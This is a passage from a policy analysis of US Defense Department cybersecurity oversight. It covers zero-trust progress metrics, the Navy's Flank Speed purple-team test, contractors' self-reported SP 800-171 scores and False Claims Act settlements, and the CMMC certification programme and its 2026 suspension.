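GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined the same question programme by programme. GAO sent questionnaires to 24 major business IT programmes, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years, and followed up where documents were missing. As of March 2025, four had no plan for implementing zero trust by the 2027 deadline, which was 30 months away. Seven of the 24 had reported delays to their overall schedules since January 2023, with a median delay of 15 months, so 30 months was not much time to plan, buy and install new technology.

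### Machinery, weapons and later dates

Congress also wanted policies for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as a military hospital's ventilation, and for weapon systems. DoD OIG found in November 2024 that the zero-trust office had not finished these policies. Zero trust is technically hard to apply to weapons. If a weapon has to keep verifying its own processes while it is firing, the checks could delay the shot and cause the mission to fail.

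The auditors recommended that the department set milestones for writing these policies. The department then promised in a "playbook" to write the operational technology policies by December 2025 and those for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026. The auditors checked that the playbook contained the milestones and closed the recommendation. This was correct because they had only asked for a plan, but the closure doesn't show that the weapons policy exists.

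The first part seems to have arrived on time. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a December 2025 slide deck by chief zero trust officer Randy Resnick, lists the guidance for operational technology as delivered and the guidance for weapons and critical infrastructure as coming soon. The slides also show ordinary IT systems due to reach advanced level in fiscal 2032. They give operational technology notional dates of fiscal 2030 for target level and 2033 for advanced, but give no date for weapon systems.

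If the department announces in 2027 that it has reached target level, that will cover its ordinary IT, but a ventilation system in one of its hospitals could be years behind.

### Attacking a finished system

The department has a better way of checking a claim than reading plans, which is to attack the system. It uses purple-team tests, in which attackers and defenders work together and compare what the attackers did with what the defenders saw. (In a red-team test, the attackers usually work without the defenders' help.)

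The best-known example is Flank Speed, the Navy's unclassified Microsoft cloud service for email, documents and other work, which has more than 560,000 users. According to PEO Digital, the Navy office behind it, a purple team first tested Flank Speed against the 91 target activities in summer 2023. A second test, in spring 2024, covered all 152 target and advanced activities. After two months of preparation and a month of testing, the testers concluded that Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

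A test like this can catch failures that a completed list would not reveal. For instance, testers can try to send out a marked file and see whether the data loss software blocks it, whether the alert reaches a person, and whether that person responds. They can also combine small weaknesses across several pillars, as a real attacker would, whereas the list treats each activity separately.

But the Navy published the result as another count of activities. PEO Digital's account doesn't say how far the attackers got or how quickly the defenders noticed them, the outcomes one would most want measured in an attack. The testers used demonstrations of the service as well as attacks, so an activity may have passed without anyone trying to break it.

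The test was also not fully independent. The participants included outsiders such as the research organisation MITRE and two Army organisations, but also PEO Digital itself and Microsoft. Defenders have to take part in a purple-team test, and Microsoft's engineers presumably know the product best, but both organisations had a strong interest in a good score. The test also assessed the service at only one point in time, and the service keeps changing. The Navy planned further audits in fiscal 2025, according to MeriTalk.

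A more serious limit is that Flank Speed was new. The Navy launched it in 2021 with zero trust built in from the start. Its chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, said the Navy could have tried to modernise its existing platform but started over because the pandemic had made remote work urgent. The Navy also abandoned another cloud after moving some people onto it, according to GovCIO Media's *How the Navy is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*.

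Most components can't replace all their existing systems. According to the department's roadmap, old systems may accept only a username and password, keep poor logs, and need custom software to connect to modern identity services. Flank Speed is good evidence that a new commercial cloud can reach target level three years early, but we can infer little from it about whether a twenty-year-old network on a military base can reach that level at all.

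### Does counting reward the easy activities?

Each activity counts equally toward the percentage, however much work it involves. Activity 6.2.1 mostly requires a component to list its security tasks and sort them by whether software could do them or people must. Activity 5.2.2 requires it to rebuild its network so that software can control the traffic. A manager who needs a better percentage by next quarter will start with Activity 6.2.1.

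DoD's estimates give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The activity list gives each activity a notional duration, without a unit, ranging from 6.3 for sorting the tasks to 39.7 for bringing personal devices and internet-connected gadgets under control. The 13 shortest activities make up 14% of the target list but only about 7% of its total estimated duration. By completing only those activities, a component could reach the department's 2025 average with about half the progress that the figure suggests. The 14% figure doesn't show whether components did this.

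One good answer to this objection is that quick activities aren't always trivial. Blocking unmanaged devices by default is among the 13 shortest, and it might stop more intruders than several of the long ones. Target level also requires all 91 activities, so a component can put off the hard ones but can't replace them with easy ones. And some components have chosen to begin with the hard work. In April 2025 the Air Force's zero-trust team met more than 100 colleagues for eight hours and gave priority to high-impact activities such as dividing networks into small segments, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*.

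The best argument for the list is that nobody could manage 58 organisations without one. If each had its own definition of zero trust, Kipe could not have seen that identity and data tagging were behind across the department, and DISA could not have told its customers that Thunderdome left six activities uncovered. According to Harper, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, argued in November 2026 that the department also has to standardise its architecture to move fast enough.

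That is a strong case for having a list, but a weaker one for treating the percentage complete as a measure of security. Stanton himself said that handing a complex zero-trust system to a military command and expecting good results is "a dream if you don't build the training mechanisms". The percentage leaves out this training. Components' plans have to cover it, but none of the 91 activities is about teaching people to operate the finished system.

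The percentage also doesn't show what happens in a real attack. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reports that hackers broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, in November 2026, putting tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), experts describe zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state. One breach ten months before the deadline can't settle whether the programme works. Better evidence would be how far the intruders moved once inside and how long they went unnoticed, because zero trust is supposed to reduce both. The department could collect those two figures after every breach and purple-team test, and publish them next to the number of activities completed.

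## Contractors scoring their own security

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 private companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and these companies often keep sensitive information on their own computers. For most of the past decade, the department has let companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) rate their own protection of it.

A contract clause from the department's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires these companies to meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. In December 2015 the department gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to comply, according to slides from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC, 2020), which carries out the government's own checks on contractors.

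All 110 requirements fell due on the same day, but the department phased in the checking. At first, a company promised to meet the requirements by signing the contract, and it did not have to report a score when the deadline came. From late 2020, companies had to post a score, and the department later tried to add outside certification through CMMC.

Many companies seem not to have known what they had promised. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cites a trade association's survey in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause, and half of those found it hard to understand. The same article analysed contractors that knew about the clause and wanted to comply, and found that none met every requirement.

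### How the score works

The department issued its scoring method in November 2019. A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it hasn't met. It loses 5 if the gap could let an attacker steal CUI or significantly exploit the network, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect.

Forty-four requirements carry 5 points, 14 carry 3 and 51 carry 1. The last of the 110, a written security plan, has no points because an assessor can't score a system without one. A company that fails all the others loses 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and ends up at −203, the lowest possible score.

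Here are two imaginary companies with three gaps each:

| Company | Unmet requirements | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reviewing which events it logs; getting an alert when logging fails; testing its plan for incidents | 1 + 1 + 1 | 107 |
| B | Scanning for vulnerabilities; fixing software flaws; keeping a standard configuration for its machines | 5 + 5 + 5 | 95 |

Two companies with ten gaps each could score 100 and 60, depending on how serious the gaps are. A company could fail all 51 of the one-point requirements and still score 59, about the same as a company that failed only ten of the most serious ones. This weighting is an improvement on the department's zero-trust percentage, which counts every activity equally. But a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a 95 means three serious gaps or 15 small ones.

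Two requirements allow partial credit. For example, a company loses 5 points if it has no multi-factor authentication, but only 3 if remote and privileged users have it and other users don't yet.

From the end of November 2020, a company needed a current score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, to be considered for new contracts covered by the clause. Pub K Group's *Parsing the Meaning of Performance Risk Scores* pointed out that the department had said there would be no passing score. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also required a company with gaps to post the date when it expected to reach 110. A company could therefore report a score of −150 and remain eligible, as long as it gave that date.

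The rules, then, did not force any company to lie, but one bidding against rivals could reasonably guess that a buyer would prefer a score of 110 to one of −150, and nobody was likely to check. The department itself assigned "low" confidence to self-scores, according to the consultancy ITG. It gave higher confidence only to "medium" and "high" assessments, which government staff carry out.

An overhaul of the purchasing rules has since removed the separate duty to post a self-score, but contractors still have to post one under CMMC, according to Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes*.

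### What the checkers found

The best early check was the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which came 19 months after the 2017 deadline. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, for reasons such as an expired contract or no CUI on the company's own network, and added one from an earlier audit. They examined the security of nine companies and found weaknesses at every one.

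Two of the nine did not use multi-factor authentication to protect the networks that held CUI, and the other seven had not put it on every workstation. (The audit's summary lists seven companies with this problem, but its text lists nine.) An administrator at one company said multi-factor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, while an official at another thought the physical security of its building made it unnecessary. A third company turned on multi-factor authentication during the audit. Six of the nine companies did not fix vulnerabilities promptly.

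We can't estimate the failure rate among thousands of contractors from nine companies that auditors did not choose at random. Still, if most contractors had met the deadline, it would be surprising that none of the nine did. The auditors also found that contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI, so the department could not have said which contractors had to comply.

Later audits found similar problems. Between 2018 and 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General published five on contractors' inconsistent implementation of the requirements. In one from 2022, the office attributed the gaps at research contractors to contracting officers who had not verified compliance.

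DIBCAC began its own assessments with a pilot in June 2019 at some of the largest contractors, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Three years later, Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the ten requirements that contractors failed most often. The requirement to use government-validated encryption was first. A company can fail it with good encryption that nobody has submitted for testing. But multi-factor authentication was second and fixing software flaws was third, and all six of the gaps in the table above are also on the list.

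A company that failed all ten would lose at most 36 points and score at least 74. To score below zero, it would have to fail many requirements beyond these common ones.

The department also had trouble meeting these requirements. GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the 110 requirements with the controls on about 2,900 of the department's own CUI systems and found that the systems met 78% of the requirements as of January 2022. That figure came from the department's records, which GAO did not verify. The contractors' requirements don't bind the department, so it broke no rule by falling short. But GAO noted that the department's systems would not have qualified to hold its own CUI if CMMC had applied.

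A contractor that met 78% of the requirements would have about 24 unmet and could score anywhere from 86 down to −10, depending on which ones it missed. The department had set itself a deadline of March 2022 for a related set of controls. Officials said that systems that missed the deadline would keep running while they made the fixes, which could take until January 2027.

### The False Claims Act

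The main penalty for a false score comes from the Justice Department under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe the government three times its losses, plus penalties. "Knowingly" also covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

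The Justice Department began using the False Claims Act systematically against poor cybersecurity in October 2021, under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. It reasons that a company's invoices are false if its contract requires certain controls and it knows it doesn't have them, even if nobody has hacked the company. Brenna Jenny, the official who oversees these cases, said they are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations", according to Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory in Cybersecurity*.

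LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, won Navy contracts in March 2021 and November 2022 to manage property and facilities at a space centre in Mississippi. In October 2021 it gave itself a perfect score of 110. DIBCAC assessed it in February 2024 and gave it −170, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). That means the company lost 280 of the 313 available points, so it met at most 33 of the 109 requirements that carry points, and possibly as few as seven.

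In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. Half of that was restitution, so the company paid double the agreed loss instead of triple. The total was about 74% of the $682,193 it had received under the contracts. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reported that the settlement included no admission or finding of liability.

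No whistleblower appears to have been involved, and Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) suggests the size of the gap between the two scores drew the Justice Department's attention. But the government took 28 months to check the score, and in the meantime the Navy awarded LOGZONE its second contract. The company also kept submitting claims for payment until March 2025, 13 months after the government scored it at −170.

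MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and Air Force, agreed in 2025 to a $4.6 million settlement. It admitted the main facts, which appear in the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, which implies no more than six gaps. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its real score was −142. According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*, the company had put only 22% of the controls in place, which would leave about 86 gaps.

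MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the database for another 11 months and corrected it only after the Justice Department served it with a subpoena. The whistleblower was the company's own head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, and he received $851,000.

After the subpoena, the company posted rising scores of 57 in June 2023, 82 that October and 110 in May 2024, all from outside assessors. The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the company had hired the consultant before the subpoena arrived. But if those scores are right, MORSECORP went from implementing about a fifth of the controls to implementing all of them in 22 months, which suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with priorities than with difficulty.

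### Do fraud suits make scores honest?

The odds of a settlement are very low. Hogan Lovells (2026) counted 16 settlements worth over $80 million from the start of the initiative to the end of 2025, and some involved companies outside defence, such as the health insurer Centene. The Defense Department has estimated that about 29,500 organisations a year receive awards containing the clause. Even if all 16 settlements had been with defence contractors, that would be about one for every 1,850 organisations over four years.

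The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance costs about $388,600 for a small company that can assess itself. The Defense Department cited that figure in July 2026 when it suspended CMMC's next phase, MeriTalk reported. It is more than half of what LOGZONE earned from its Navy contracts in four years. If a dishonest company assumed a one in 100 chance of a settlement like LOGZONE's, which is far higher than the real rate, its expected cost would be about $5,000. A company that cared only about money would therefore post a false score of 110.

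The threat probably deters more than this arithmetic implies. A company is much more likely to be caught if it tells a large lie and employs people who know about it, since any of them could collect a reward like the one MORSECORP's head of security got. Whistleblower suits also begin under seal, so the public count lags behind the real number of cases. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that total recoveries more than tripled in each of the past two years, with nine settlements bringing in more than $52 million in fiscal 2025.

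However, the threat works best on people who know their score is false, and much less well on a small manufacturer that misread the requirements and sincerely believes it has earned a 100. It may even discourage such a company from checking its score, because the consultant's report that MORSECORP commissioned became some of the best evidence against MORSECORP. The act's rule against deliberate ignorance is supposed to prevent this, but it is hard to prove that a company deliberately avoided hiring a consultant.

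The legal theory is also less secure than the settlements suggest, because companies usually settle before a judge rules. Hogan Lovells describes the government's arguments in these cases as largely untested.

The suits probably deter some flagrant lies and seem to have helped at least one company fix its security, but they are a poor substitute for checking. A modest programme of random government assessments would catch honest mistakes as well as lies, and it would not depend on unhappy security staff reporting their employer.

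### Higher scores and less confidence

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 asked contractors how far they trusted their own scores. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissioned one of them from Merrill Research, which questioned 302 contractors in May. The results, as reported by MeriTalk, cover five years of average scores and three years of confidence:

| Year | Average self-reported score | "Extremely" or "very" confident in its accuracy |
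|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Only 67% of the contractors in the 2026 survey said they had submitted a score at all.

Some contractors may have inflated their scores, but their lower confidence could have other causes. A company that reports a score of 51 is claiming dozens of working controls, so it has more claims that could be wrong than a company that reports −12, which has little reason to exaggerate and can easily be confident that it's no better than that. Contractors have also had more contact with assessors as CMMC has come into force, and people often become less sure of their answers after seeing how someone else scores them.

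The 45-point jump between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain. It is equivalent to the average company fixing nine of the most serious gaps in a year. The prospect of CMMC may have pushed companies to fix gaps or to interpret the requirements more leniently. Changes in who answered the survey could also account for some of the increase. Nobody has published a set of government assessments that would settle the question. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the head of Merrill Research as saying that measuring progress "requires looking beyond the reported score itself".

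Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* seems to contradict the first survey. It found that 96% of contractors were confident their score would hold up under scrutiny, although only 60% had a current one on file. Part of the difference is that Kiteworks appears to have counted people who were only "somewhat" confident, and CyberSheath did not. Kiteworks also surveyed many European companies, just after the Defense Department had suspended the outside assessments that might have proved contractors wrong.

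Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data, and CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so both gain if contractors feel unready. Kiteworks' most quoted figure is that only 29% of contractors can back up their confidence, but this depends on counting a cloud platform of the kind it sells as part of the proof. A short test of what contractors knew about their remaining obligations was more useful. Contractors who were "very confident" in their security scores averaged 2.48 out of 4 on the test, and so did those who were "somewhat confident". If that holds more widely, a buyer can't learn much from how confident a contractor sounds.

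### Self-attestation outside defence

Civilian agencies tried a simpler form of self-attestation for software. In September 2022, OMB told them in memorandum M-22-18 to get a signed statement from each company that made their software, confirming that it followed secure development practices, such as protecting the systems on which its programmers build the code. The form had no score, and a company that couldn't vouch for every practice could submit a plan for closing the gaps.

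OMB withdrew M-22-18 and one other software memo in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05, and each agency now decides what assurance it needs. Agencies that know their suppliers well may ask better questions than those on a standard form. But an agency that asks a supplier for no statement leaves the Justice Department with less basis for acting against that supplier if its practices turn out to be poor.

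The government is moving towards a common rule for CUI. DFARS 252.204-7012 covers only the Defense Department's contractors. In January 2025 the officials who write purchasing rules for the whole government proposed extending the requirements of SP 800-171 to other agencies' contractors, and in June 2026 they revised the proposal. The 2025 version had no equivalent of CMMC's outside certification, so it would have relied mostly on contractors' own word. It included a standard form on which an agency would tell a contractor what CUI a contract involved. The inspector general had found in 2019 that the Defense Department often failed to tell contractors this, and a contractor can't accurately score its protection of CUI without being told which files are CUI.

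## Outside certification of defence contractors: CMMC

The Defense Department launched CMMC in 2019 in response to contractors that overstated their own security. Before a company could win a contract involving defence-related CUI, an outside assessor would have to confirm that the company met the requirements of SP 800-171. The department eventually chose 10 November 2026 as the date when outside assessment would start to become mandatory, but it suspended the requirement in July 2026.

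### Two versions of the programme

CMMC grew out of the inspector general's 2019 audit of nine contractors. Congress then told the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors by February 2020, according to the department's history of the rule. The first version had five levels. Contractors objected to its complexity and to the price of outside assessments. Many of the objections came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, as GAO noted.

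In November 2021 the department suspended its pilots and announced a simpler version with three levels. Turning this into regulations took almost four years. In October 2024 the department finalised the rule that created the programme, and in September 2025 it finalised the rule that put the programme into contracts.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
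|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information that isn't meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or, if the CUI is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110, plus 24 more | The government's own assessors (DIBCAC), every three years |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements.

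Despite its name, CMMC is not much of a maturity model. A company doesn't climb from one level to the next as it improves, because its level depends on how sensitive its information is. Levels 1 and 2 also added no security requirements to those already in contracts. What the department staged was the strictness of the check and the number of contracts that called for it:

| Phase | Planned start | What the phase added |
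|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts |

Programme managers decide which level a contract needs, so the scheme depends on their knowing the rules. The office that runs CMMC wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff, about 113,000 people, to take a voluntary introductory course within a year of the programme's start. GAO found that 267 had completed it by September 2025, two months before Phase 1 began.

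### Passing with gaps

A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 on a Level 2 assessment can receive a conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it closes the remaining gaps. If it doesn't close them within 180 days, the conditional status expires.

The rule also limits which requirements a company can postpone. They must be worth a single point, with a narrow exception for encryption, and a few single-point requirements can't be postponed either. The department's *CMMC FAQs* call the requirements that a company can't postpone "critical".

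This fixes a weakness in the scoring method. Both imaginary companies in the previous section scored above 88, but only Company A, with three minor gaps, could get conditional status. Company B would have to fix its three serious gaps first.

The 180-day limit is another improvement on the earlier rules, which let a company choose its own date for reaching 110. However, a company that assessed itself also confirms for itself that it has closed the gaps, according to the department's *About CMMC* page. Under the suspension, self-assessment is the only kind of Level 2 assessment that the department can require through CMMC.

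### Who assesses, and who assesses the assessors

For an outside assessment, a company chooses an assessor firm from an online marketplace and pays it under a private contract. The assessors read the company's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its security measures. They work through the 320 objectives into which NIST has divided the 110 requirements.

A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises the assessor firms under an unpaid contract with the department. The Cyber AB also enforces a code of conduct and hears appeals. ISACA, a professional association, trains and certifies the individual assessors, a job it took over from a subsidiary of the Cyber AB. Before a firm can start work, DIBCAC must assess the firm's network against the same 110 requirements.

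DIBCAC's check makes an assessor firm less likely to leak its clients' secrets, but it doesn't test how strictly the firm will assess those clients. The appeals process doesn't help much with leniency either, because a company that passes too easily has no reason to appeal. The department could find lenient firms by having DIBCAC reassess a random sample of certified companies and publishing how often it disagreed with the original result.

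### The capacity sum

In March 2026 GAO reported that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they had not assessed outside factors such as this because they could not control them, and that they had not known they needed to document them. The first reason is odd because contingency plans are mostly for things that planners can't control, as the department's own risk guide says.

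If a shortage arose, officials planned to waive the assessment requirement for some contracts. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying that companies were following the rules. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to plan for outside factors, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April.

The shortage was easy to foresee. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to contractors, estimates that about 80,000 companies would need assessment. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has put the number at more than 100,000. Because certificates last three years, even the lower estimate means about 26,700 assessments a year once the programme is fully running.

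About 2,000 contractors obtained Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and mid-August 2026 (The Cyber AB, 2026), or roughly 1,250 a year.

| | Needed each year | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| All assessments | About 26,700 | About 1,250 |
| Per assessor firm, with 110 firms | About 243, or one every working day | About 11, or one a month |

At the existing pace, only about 3,750 companies (less than 5% of 80,000) could hold valid certificates at any one time, because the oldest certificates would expire as assessors issued new ones.

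This comparison overstates the shortage. Phase 2 had not begun, so most companies had no contractual need for a certificate. The 1,250 a year reflects how many companies wanted to be assessed early, and the assessors may have been able to handle many more. The 80,000 companies also would not all have needed certificates in November 2026, because Phase 2 would have applied as contracts came up, and CMMC would have reached all covered contracts only in November 2028.

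The supply of assessors was also growing. GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026 the Cyber AB had more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 assessors. Much of the coverage of the suspension mentioned "around 100 assessors", but that figure refers to firms. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

That forecast was optimistic but not absurd. If each assessment needs a team of three, and each assessor can take part in 20 assessments a year, the programme would need about 4,000 assessors. If the number of assessors had kept growing by about 58 a month, as it did between December and August, there would have been about 2,700 by the end of 2028. That would have been too few at 20 assessments a year, but just enough if each assessor could take part in 30.

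Repeat assessments and renewals could also have added to the load. Companies that failed would need another assessment, and those with a conditional status would need a second visit. Certificates issued in 2025 would expire in 2028, so the first renewals would arrive just as Phase 4 brought in the last new companies.

The contractors may also have been a bottleneck. The average self-reported score in the 2026 survey was 51, which is 37 points short of a conditional pass. More assessors would not have helped those companies until they had fixed their networks. But experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) argued that more assessors would also reduce fees and waiting times, which might have encouraged more companies to start.

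### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones through two memoranda (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*). One set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days and asked industry for comments. Its title was "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion" (Greenberg Traurig, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*). The other memorandum told contracting officers how to handle contracts and calls for bids that already required an outside assessment. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised contractors to expect amendments removing those requirements.

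The 110 requirements still apply. Companies must keep scoring themselves, and the department has promised "select government-led assessments", though it hasn't said how many. For now it is using a list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

Davies said the main reasons for the pause were cost and the shortage of assessors. "The math just simply doesn't math for small to medium-sized businesses," she told reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Michael Duffey, the department's head of acquisition, said the pause would prevent CMMC from forcing companies out of the defence market.

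Both concerns were reasonable, but the department had known about them for years. It had shelved the first version of CMMC partly because of the cost to small businesses, and GAO had warned it about the assessors four months earlier. The department had also designed the phases to give the assessment industry time to grow, but made no plan for the industry growing too slowly. A trigger based on a condition rather than a date might have worked better. For example, the department could have started Phase 2 with its most sensitive contracts and widened it each time the number of assessors reached a published threshold.

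### Why the cost estimates differ

The Small Business Administration estimated that CMMC with outside certification costs a small company about $593,800, while the Defense Department estimated about $102,000 for the same level. Nearly all the public argument about CMMC's cost depends on which estimate one uses.

*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), best explains the gap. The department's figure covers only the cost of being assessed. About $31,000 of it goes to the assessor firm, and the rest is what the company spends on preparing for the assessment, gathering documents and taking part. PreVeil similarly estimates the assessment fee at $30,000 to $50,000.

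The department left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors were supposed to have met them by the end of 2017. The SBA's figure is a total, so it also includes the cost of bringing a deficient network up to standard. That can require new login tools, encryption, a separate network for CUI and staff to run it all. Much of this cost recurs every year.

The department's figure is the better measure of what CMMC added to existing law, because a company can't fairly blame a new inspection for the cost of obeying an old rule. But a machine shop deciding whether to bid for defence work has to budget for the full cost. If it never met the old requirements, as many companies didn't, the inspection means it must now pay to meet them.

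By the SBA's estimates, the suspension should save an honest company only about a third of its compliance cost. The SBA put the cost at about $388,600 for a company that can assess itself, which is $205,200 less than for one that needs outside certification. The company still has to pay the remaining two-thirds because the 110 requirements still apply. It would save much more than a third only if it took the end of outside checking as permission not to comply.

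That $205,200 is still about twice the department's estimate for an assessment, perhaps partly because nervous companies pay for extra help. The Cyber AB, which had to pass a government assessment of its own, paid for a practice assessment first and described it as extremely helpful.

The way companies recover these costs also favours firms that already have defence work. A firm with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge some of its security spending to the government, while one with a fixed-price contract has to build the cost into its bid. A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it earns anything from defence work, while its established rivals already have compliant networks.

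### Small companies leaving

The department justified the pause by arguing that CMMC was driving away small companies it badly needs. SBA (2026) welcomed the suspension and said small contractors had warned for months of "costly bureaucratic burdens". SBA officials told the department that CMMC was the number one topic when the agency's head, Kelly Loeffler, toured small and medium-sized businesses. They also estimated that the later phases could cost such businesses more than $7 billion a year.

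Callye Keen, who runs a small defence manufacturer in Virginia, said that each year he has to choose between buying another machine, investing in a robot, hiring an engineer, and meeting CMMC. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* quotes him speaking as Davies, Duffey and Loeffler toured his factory.

This is good evidence that small companies dislike the cost, and weaker evidence that many have left because of it. The department does not appear to have published a count of companies that quit over CMMC, and the comments it collected do not settle the matter. It received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that more than half supported a pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The supporters included the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies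 that sell to the government. But at least half of the companies facing a costly inspection would probably favour postponing it even if few had left.

Some of the burden also came from buyers who asked for more than the rules required. CSIS found that large contractors were increasingly demanding Level 2 from small suppliers whose work didn't involve CUI, in case they needed to share some later. The government's inconsistent marking of CUI added to the burden. If officials mark too many documents as CUI, more companies need Level 2, and each has to protect more of its network. Narrower marking would cut costs and shorten the queue for assessors without weakening the protection of anything important.

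### The case for outside assessors

The Cyber AB replied that the department has only three ways of checking contractors: trusting them to assess themselves, inspecting them with its own staff, or relying on accredited outsiders. It argued that outside certification is the only workable choice, because self-assessment has already failed, even with the threat of fraud suits, and the government could never build a large enough inspectorate.

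Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who helped launch CMMC, also defended it. Arrington (2026) argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that it was not the time to loosen the standard.

The Cyber AB's claim about self-assessment fits the record well, although the organisation exists to accredit assessors and so can be expected to favour outside assessment. LOGZONE is the most extreme example, but in a 2022 review the inspector general found that all ten research contractors examined were breaking the rules.

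The Cyber AB's most persuasive evidence for outside assessment is its own experience. It admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report gaps to their bosses are reporting what could look like their own failings. A small contractor, such as a 20-person machine shop, is unlikely to assess itself more rigorously than the body that oversees CMMC assessments.

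Its argument that small companies can afford certification is less convincing. The evidence is that about 80% of assessor firms are small businesses, which had to meet the same 110 requirements without a defence contract to help cover the cost. But these firms work in computer security and can sell assessments once they pass, whereas a company that makes brackets has neither advantage.

The Cyber AB also acknowledged that, to pass, it produced lengthy documents in wording and formats that others strongly recommended, and wrote risk assessments to match the controls' language and the keywords that assessors look for. It judged this paperwork out of proportion to its security value. This is compliance theatre in the narrow sense, and it happened at an organisation that supports the programme. The Cyber AB thought that multi-factor authentication, limits on users' access, logging and patching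 were the controls that reduced risk most.

Davies made a broader criticism in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment checks security at one point in time, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also complained that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running during an attack. That is a real gap in the programme. But her point about timing applies equally to the self-assessments that the department kept when it paused independent assessments, because companies also perform those every three years.

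Nobody appears to have published a comparison of breach rates between certified companies and similar companies that only scored themselves. With about 2,000 certified contractors, the department could begin to make that comparison, although the companies that volunteered early were probably more careful to start with.

### Companies that prepared early

Davies told companies that had already spent money on CMMC that every dollar spent on security was wise: "that is not money that is spent in vain".

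That is true of the money they spent on security, because a company that set up multi-factor authentication is harder to attack whatever the department does about certificates. It is less true of the money they spent on proving they were secure. Suppose two similar companies have equally good networks, and one pays $102,000 for certification in the spring of 2026 while the other waits. Since July both have been able to bid for the same contracts with self-assessments, and the company that waited can afford to bid lower.

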